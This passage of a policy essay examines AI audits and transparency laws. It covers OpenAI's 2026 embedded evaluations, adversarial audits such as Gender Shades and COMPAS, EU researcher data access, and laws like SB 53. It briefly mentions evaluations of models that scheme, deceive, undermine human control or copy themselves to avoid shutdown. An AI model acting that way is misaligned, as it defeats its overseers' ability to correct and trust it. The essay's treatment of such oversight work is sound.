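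Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. Ten days later the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, which include giving it time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports. On November 16 it announced agreements with four organisations:

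- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring systems too.
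- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation in its models.
- Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models as they work, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence, but an outsider might still wonder how freely it would criticise a company that had wanted to buy it.

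Transluce published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what it received.

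Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because a dangerous model could do harm inside a company before the public uses it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but the agreement doesn't guarantee the unredacted version to anyone outside OpenAI and the foundation that controls it.

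Apollo's terms give it somewhat more protection from pressure. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, although Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

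OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods", during which assessors hold back a finding. A delay lets engineers repair a flaw before attackers read about it. Unless the agreement sets a firm limit on the delay, it could also let the company release a product before customers see the finding.

Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work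 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

OpenAI can end these arrangements without expelling anyone, by letting the pilots expire. Transluce hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't settled, so it will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. Gujarat's auditors faced much the same temptation, though they wanted another fee rather than further access.

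### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, five weeks before these agreements, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

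The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its investigation. Its account may be accurate, and a company can reasonably punish an employee who sends secrets through an insecure channel, even to a trusted recipient. Whoever is right, employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about an evaluator will probably say less to outside evaluators, who rely on employees to tell them what to look for. A list of approved contacts protects employees who follow it by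 making the rules clearer, but it also lets the company know who has been talking.

An agreement could reduce the problem by letting any employee speak privately to the evaluators about safety and having someone outside the company review any punishment that follows. OpenAI could still protect real secrets by binding the evaluators to confidentiality instead of restricting its staff.

### Grading the audits

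Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should state how much confidence each audit deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

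The levels would stop a company from presenting a six-week visit as a full inspection. They would also make clear that even a good audit today can't rule out that the company deceived the auditor. Careful readers would find this useful, but a company's opponents could quote it against every audit. Many people would also not know whether "level 1" was the best grade or the worst. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks as a model changes, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change.

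Their other safeguards deal more directly with dependence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies could not shop for the easiest ones. Anyone moving between an auditor and a company it had audited, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but their main proposal would still let a company choose and pay its auditor. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain influence, and perhaps business, if the plan succeeded. Their interest in the plan doesn't make it wrong, and they are also the people who know most about auditing AI companies.

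The plan also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. An equivalent for AI could provide the repeat checks that worked in Gujarat, but it would still be subject to politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the accounting board's members, and in July 2025 the board's chair resigned at the request of the commission's new Republican chairman.

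### Assigning auditors and sharing the cost

The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to developers. Participating developers would pay fees to support the system. An auditor could then publish a harsh report without losing its next assignment, because developers would have no say in who audits them.

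The scheme's main weakness is that developers would choose whether to join. The companies with most to hide could stay out, or leave after a bad report, and the scheme would lose their fees. Congress could make membership a condition of selling to the government, which would put pressure on most large developers to join without requiring a general licence. In Gujarat, the law required plants to submit an audit, but roughly three in ten still failed to do so each year.

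Random assignment would also be harder with so few auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could all take much the same samples, but AI evaluators specialise. It would make little sense to send experts in biological weapons to assess a model's tendency to deceive. The clearinghouse could draw lots among the firms qualified for each task, but for some tasks there may be only one or two, and their staff may have friends at every large developer.

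The clearinghouse could also be misused politically. The federation argues that *Trump v. Slaughter* has weakened independent agencies, so private auditors should do the technical work while the government oversees them. But the president would probably control the clearinghouse too, and whoever controls it could accredit friendly auditors or assign the toughest ones to a company out of favour. Random assignment by a published method would limit biased assignments, because outsiders could check the draw, but it would not prevent biased accreditation.

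### Licensing private verifiers

A third proposal would let private organisations compete to regulate AI companies under government licences. In a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets", the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments should set the results they want, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. Ball's certification scheme is similar but voluntary, and companies that join would get protection from some lawsuits.

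Supporters expect private verifiers to learn faster than a government agency and to pay well enough to attract people who understand the technology. But companies might pick the most lenient verifier, as Gujarat's plants did. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient verifiers and revoke their licences. That requires officials who can tell a good verifier from a bad one, and a shortage of such officials is one of the reasons for using private verifiers.

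Taking away a licence is also difficult when few firms hold one. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained to audit most of the world's biggest companies, and regulators have had to consider what would happen if they lost another. A market with three AI verifiers would be even more fragile. If the government assigned verifiers to AI companies, it could still use private expertise while removing much of the temptation to please those companies, but verifiers would have less reason to compete by offering a better service.

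### Accurate audits and public trust

Duflo and colleagues measured whether the audits were accurate, but not whether anyone, including people who lived near the plants, believed the reports.

The closest evidence on whether people believe auditors comes from finance. In 2020 the economists Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that American share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings reports after a new accounting board began inspecting auditors, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. But investors study these reports closely and lose money if they misjudge them. Most people will hear about an AI audit from a headline, and some will first want to know which political side the auditor is on.

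More honest auditing could make an industry look worse. In Gujarat, auditors under the new terms reported higher pollution than auditors under the old ones, although the plants they visited later became cleaner. If AI audits improved in the same way, the public would first notice a run of alarming findings. People who already distrusted the companies might take these as proof that AI was becoming more dangerous, and the companies' supporters might decide that the new auditors were biased.

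## What do audits carried out without a company's consent add?

Researchers who audit a company without its consent, in what is called an adversarial audit, have no inside access to lose by writing a harsh report. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) credit academics, journalists and campaigners with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm. Their work has led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal or redesign of products.

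### Getting evidence without permission

Outside auditors get most of their evidence in four ways:

- Test accounts: researchers sign up as a particular kind of user and record what happens. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and reported that it told them how to get drunk or hide an eating disorder.
- Purchased access: many companies sell programmers a direct connection to their models. An auditor can buy one, send the same set of inputs to several companies and score the answers.
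- Donated data: volunteers share what a service shows them. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, recruited about 1,500 people to install a browser add-on that recorded their Instagram feeds.
- Public or leaked records: journalists can request files from a government agency that uses an algorithm, or receive documents from an employee.

Audits carried out without a company's consent give the public information that the company hasn't approved. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) treats such information as one of the conditions for holding AI companies to the public interest, because people can't challenge a decision effectively if its maker controls all the facts.

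Auditors who test a model as customers see only the product on sale. They can't examine a model before its release or one that the company uses only internally, and they usually can't switch off its safeguards. The company may also change the model before the audit appears, after which nobody can repeat the test.

Auditors who work without a company's consent choose their own targets, and tend to pick famous companies and products that are easy to buy. They are independent of the company, but a campaign group that runs audits may depend on donors who expect bad news, and might not publish a test that found nothing wrong. The auditors' politics can also raise doubts about their findings, most obviously when they test chatbots for political slant.

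### Gender Shades

The best-known adversarial audit of an AI product was done with purchased access. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, could tell from a photograph whether someone was male or female. In two photograph collections commonly used for such tests, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set from pictures of members of parliament in Africa and Europe. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

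The researchers sent their results to the companies about two months before publication, then publicly named the companies in February 2018. In August 2018 Buolamwini and a colleague repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in the first audit. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
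|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their products improved most for darker-skinned women. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, suggests that public naming worked, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too. The named companies could also have rebuilt the published test and tuned their products to it.

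A later audit supports both the optimistic and the sceptical reading. *Saving Face* (2020) reported that Amazon, which had by then been publicly audited and had updated its product, had a gap of only 0.5 points on the same task. Another company, Clarifai, still had a gap of 19.1 points. But Amazon and Microsoft had larger gaps on other face analysis tasks, for which no one had publicly shamed them, so companies may fix only the problems an auditor measures.

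IBM's response also showed how much a result can depend on a technical choice. The company reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up audit found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%.

### From one audit to routine testing

Gender Shades also influenced government testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, as Raji and colleagues point out. In December 2019 it published its first large study of these differences, which Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits Gender Shades with prompting. NIST examined 189 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched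 photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white.

The face recognition industry has a fair complaint about how people used the original audit. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, quotes NIST's objection that Gender Shades and a similar study did not test face recognition. Guessing someone's gender is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Buolamwini and Gebru had described their task accurately, but journalists and campaigners often cited the 35% figure as if it applied to police searches. NIST's own tests then found a racial gap in face recognition too, so the campaigners' conclusion was broadly correct, even though the figure they cited came from a different task.

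In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism and policing, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. The audits had helped make the technology controversial, but the protests probably determined the timing.

Facial recognition has since become much more accurate, but still not equally accurate for everyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, among the ten best systems in NIST's tests, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that the difference between racial groups in practice was closer to 1.5 times. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026)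 reported that the gaps remained in NIST's latest results.

Better software also takes time to reach the people it affects. A British government laboratory recently found worrying results in the face recognition software behind the national police database. The police were still using a version from 2020, although the vendor had released several updates since.

Companies can use a critic's method to advertise themselves. Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs it took from the internet, boasted that it was 100% accurate across all groups according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Raji and colleagues object that accuracy did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview obtained the photographs.

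### When the auditor and the company are both right

Courts in parts of the United States use a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained scores for thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. It concluded that the score was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk.

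Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant much the same thing for both groups, since similar shares of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

Both calculations were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why the two kinds of fairness conflict, using four quantities that anyone can calculate for each group:

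- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. Northpointe compared this between the groups.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score rates high risk. ProPublica's main complaint was about this rate.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates low risk.

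For any group, these quantities must satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of the first group reoffend and only 30% of the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
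| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | about 0.17 |

In both groups, 60% of people rated high-risk reoffend, and the score catches 60% of reoffenders. But people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk if they are in the first group. The designer could lower that group's false positive rate to 17% and keep its high-risk ratings right 60% of the time, but the score would then miss about 74% of the group's reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or high-risk ratings are never wrong.

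In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, those base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap. But "reoffending" here means a new arrest, and if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are biased in a way that can't be detected from the equation.

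An audit can establish how often a score is wrong, for whom, and whether the vendor describes it truthfully. It can also show that a rival product makes fewer mistakes for every group. It can't settle whether a court should care more about people wrongly labelled dangerous or about a rating that means the same thing for everyone, or how many harmless requests an AI safeguard should refuse to block one attack.

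ProPublica published its data, so Northpointe's defenders and independent academics could check its figures, though they still disagreed about what was fair. Few evaluators who work inside AI companies can let their readers check their figures in this way.

### A legal right to data in Europe

A law can give outsiders access that a company would rather refuse. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) does so for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections, children and fundamental rights. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Qualified researchers can ask the platform directly for public data, such as posts, and vetted researchers can request data that the platform does not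 publish.

The vetted route opened on October 29, 2025, and works roughly as follows:

1. A researcher at a research organisation applies to a national regulator, discloses who funds the work and shows that it is independent of commercial interests.
2. The regulator of the country where the platform has its European base checks the application and, if satisfied, sends the platform a formal request.
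3. The platform must supply the data or, within 15 days, ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.
4. The European Commission can penalise a platform that does not comply. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

The system has been slow to start. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* reports that in May 2026 regulators were still assessing applications, and the Commission met the platforms to prepare for the first requests. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) warns of legal, technical and organisational barriers to the research the law was meant to allow.

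The Commission has enforced the 2023 duty to share public data against Elon Musk's social network X. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports the Commission's findings that X had used restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting data themselves. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for this and other breaches. The following July it accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access and drop contract terms that forbid them to collect public data automatically. The board of national regulators had called the plan "overall inadequate", according to Tech Policy Press' *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. X has six months to carry out the plan, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission or the board was right.

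These rules now extend to an AI chatbot. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, finds the label odd but explains that the Act has no category for large AI services. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. Researchers will probably be able to study how ChatGPT answers voters or teenagers, but they are much less likely to be able to use the Act to examine a model that OpenAI has not released.

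Article 40 makes researchers less dependent on companies but more dependent on regulators, who decide which researchers qualify for the most valuable data. That should reassure people who distrust only the companies, but people who think Brussels wants to censor American platforms may see the researchers as part of that effort.

### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Elsewhere, researchers who test a company without permission usually break its terms of service, and the company can close their accounts or sue them. AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project in 2021 after Facebook objected. AlgorithmWatch said it couldn't risk a court case against such a large company. Facebook said it had not threatened to sue.

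X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over reports that hate speech had spread on the platform, alleging that the group had collected data improperly and driven away advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a failed lawsuit takes researchers' time and money for lawyers, and a large company can bear both much more easily.

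Governments can also pressure critics. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and accused them of pushing American platforms to suppress opinions. A critic who is independent of the companies may therefore still look partisan to the government's supporters.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test models in good faith and report serious flaws responsibly. Independent reviewers, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies, so that companies would not be choosing their own critics.

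Protecting researchers from account suspension matters as much as protecting them from legal action, because a company's automatic systems can't easily distinguish a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to build a bomb from someone who wants to build one. This difficulty is also the main objection to safe harbours, since criminals would have a reason to pose as researchers. Prior review reduces that risk, but it slows urgent work and may exclude people without a university or a well-known employer. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it wants, so a statute would protect researchers better.

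American law partly protects people who audit a company's systems without its consent. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal law against computer hacking, and since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under it. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It was also written for people who look for security flaws, so those who test for bias or bad advice are less certain that it covers them.

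### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Companies often answer a hostile audit by attacking its method. When the ACLU reported in 2018 that Amazon's face recognition product had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots, Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence setting of 80% rather than the 99% it recommended for police work. The ACLU answered that many customers will use the default setting. Both points were reasonable, but each side made its case after seeing the result, when neither had much reason to give way.

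In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and say in advance what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it in a disagreement with Matthew Killingsworth. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income beyond a moderately high level, while Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and reported in 2023 that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off for the unhappiest minority.

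The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, tried a version of this with people who disagreed about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it recruited 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought this very unlikely. The worried group were experts in AI or related risks, while most of the sceptics had excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks in 2023, they exchanged arguments and looked for questions whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together.

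The two groups hardly changed their views. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not what changed their estimates. The groups seemed to understand each other quite well by the end, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap. They differed more in their general expectations about how fast the world changes and how much evidence an unusual claim needs.

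One of the most useful questions was whether, before 2030, METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. So people on both sides were prepared to treat an outside test as evidence. But they expected the answer to resolve only a small part of their disagreement, because they would still differ on what such an ability meant for humanity's survival.

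This small study involved unusually committed people arguing about events decades away. An audit of an existing model should be easier to agree on. A company and one of its critics could settle the version, the questions, the scoring and the confidence setting in advance, have a third party run the test, and promise to publish the results either way. But the company would have to cooperate, so the critic would give up some of the freedom that makes an adversarial audit valuable.

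### Do people believe critics more?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether the public trusts a critic's audit of an AI company more than one the company arranged. A survey experiment could test this fairly cheaply by showing people the same findings and randomly varying who they are told carried out the audit and who paid for it.

Research on medicine suggests that company money lowers credibility, at least among experts. In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied whether a drug company or the government's National Institutes of Health was said to have paid for them. The doctors judged the company-funded trials less rigorous and were less willing to prescribe the drugs, even when the trials were equally well designed. But the other funder was a respected public body, which is quite different from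 a campaign group with known opinions.

Political research suggests that people are more persuasive when they speak against their apparent interest. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A correction from a Republican politician, who might have been expected to spread the rumour, worked better than one from a Democrat or a neutral source. If the same holds for AI, a long-standing critic would be most persuasive when it clears a company, and an evaluator on friendly terms with the company would be most persuasive when it reports a danger. The company's supporters would expect the critic to find fault, so they may discount its criticism even when it is right.

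## Does forcing companies to publish more raise public trust?

Experiments on openness in government give little support to the hope that forcing AI companies to publish more will raise public trust. California's legislators had that hope. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, claims in its findings that "public trust in these technologies would significantly benefit from access to information" about what frontier models can do. Critics and company-approved auditors both have to persuade people who may doubt their motives. A transparency mandate seems to avoid that problem, because the company has to publish the information itself and anyone can read it.

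### What the laws make public

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines using nearly the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company can comply by saying that none were.

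The most alarming information goes only to officials. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These reports and summaries are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must send legislators and the governor a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers won't learn which company had an incident.

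New York's RAISE Act, as amended by state Senate bill *S. 8828*, copies most of this. It also creates a developer-funded office in the state's financial regulator and requires privately held developers to name anyone who owns 5% or more. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

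Under European Union rules, AI developers tell regulators more and the public less than they do under California's SB 53. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and give regulators technical documentation on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission can also test models itself, a power that SB 53 doesn't give to any Californian agency.

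| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Published | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Summary of training data, some safety summaries |
| Confidential | Incident reports, risks from internal use | Incident reports, risks from internal use | Technical documentation, full safety reports, incident reports |
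| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The thresholds differ too. The EU presumes that a model poses serious risks at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation.

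### Trust, but who verifies?

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Companies know the technology best, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

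*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides little checking and that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law mostly supports this criticism. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the result "a very light-touch approach". The state Senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to none. Disclosure may be the easiest form of oversight for opposing parties to support because it requires the least from anyone.

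One year on, outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, explained any major change within 30 days, and released a risk summary with each new model. But they can't tell from these documents whether the company ran its tests as described or reported every incident. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

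Their report also shows how small this field is. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential filings. The report discloses these moves, and California needs people who understand the subject, but readers who already suspect that companies and regulators are too close will still find the moves uncomfortable.

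### What experiments on openness have found

The most favourable evidence comes from *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, a meta-analysis that pooled 436 estimates from 49 studies. It found that transparency had an average positive effect of 0.13 on trust in government. If that figure is a correlation, as is usual in such work, transparency accounts for less than 2% of the variation in trust.

Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed the literature and found that the link between transparency and trust depends on the research design. Observational studies frequently report a positive link, but they may overstate the effect of transparency. An honest government has less to hide, so it may be both more open and more trusted without either causing the other. People who like an agency may also be more likely to describe it as open.

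Experiments avoid this problem by randomly varying what people see. The Dutch researcher Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen ran three for *Transparency and trust* and concluded that transparency is a "hygiene factor". People expect it, so it doesn't raise their trust, but they may trust a government less if its openness disappoints them. In one experiment, people who saw more information about how a local council made decisions thought the council less competent. A later experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea also found weak and sometimes negative effects.

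Another online experiment, *Transparency and Trust in Government*, is slightly more encouraging. Among people who knew little about the subject and tended to distrust government, a high level of transparency improved their view of the organisation's benevolence (whether it cares about citizens). A low level of transparency made it look less competent, even to people who tended to trust government. So a partly open institution may do worse than a fully open one, and distrustful people may be the ones who respond to full openness. These results come from small groups within one experiment, though, and could easily fail to replicate.

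Knowing that they have a right to see government records may not, by itself, make people trust government more. *Latent transparency and trust in government* tested the effect of telling American adults about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, or about open government data. Knowing about the act made no difference to trust, or lowered it slightly. AI companies probably can't expect much credit merely for having a safety report on their websites.

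In experiments by the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht, openness helped more with decisions about matters such as culture and leisure than with those that trade off human life or well-being, such as which patients should receive treatment. People seem to dislike watching officials make such trade-offs, and decisions about dangerous AI models involve them too. But she and her colleagues found that publishing the reasons for a decision could do about as much for its legitimacy as letting people watch the whole process. An AI regulator could give its reasons without revealing test questions or security flaws.

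Nearly all of this research is about governments, and much of it comes from small, fairly trusting countries. Readers might be more suspicious of a company that profits from looking safe. No published experiment appears to have tested whether SB 53 or the European rules changed anyone's trust in AI.

A mandate could still be worth having if it improved companies' behaviour. *25 Years of Transparency Research* concluded that government openness increases participation, improves financial management and reduces corruption, but does less for trust and legitimacy. Chen and Ganapati (2023), in *Do transparency mechanisms reduce government corruption?*, pooled earlier studies and found a small reduction in corruption. The effect was larger on subjective measures than on objective ones, so appearances may have improved more than conduct. In O'Neill's terms, a mandate may make a company somewhat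 more trustworthy without making it more trusted.

### Why openness disappoints

Like more honest audits, disclosure often reveals failures, so a company that reports its accidents can look worse than a rival that keeps quiet. Totals are also hard to interpret. If California's incident count doubles in 2028, models may have become more dangerous or companies may be reporting more honestly, and anonymous figures won't show which.

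Prior distrust affects how people read what a company publishes. Its admirers see a blacked-out paragraph as a sensible precaution, while its opponents see a cover-up. A reassuring report doesn't help with people who think the company lies, because they will assume the report is false too. Governments that demand openness can have the same problem, as the White House does while its framework for voluntary testing remains unpublished.

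Few people read the documents companies publish. Computer scientists estimated in 2008 that it would take an American hundreds of hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Safety reports on frontier models are longer and more technical, so most people will rely on an account from someone they already trust. It is therefore important that specialists with different politics can check the same report.

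### New York's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to hire an independent auditor every year. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

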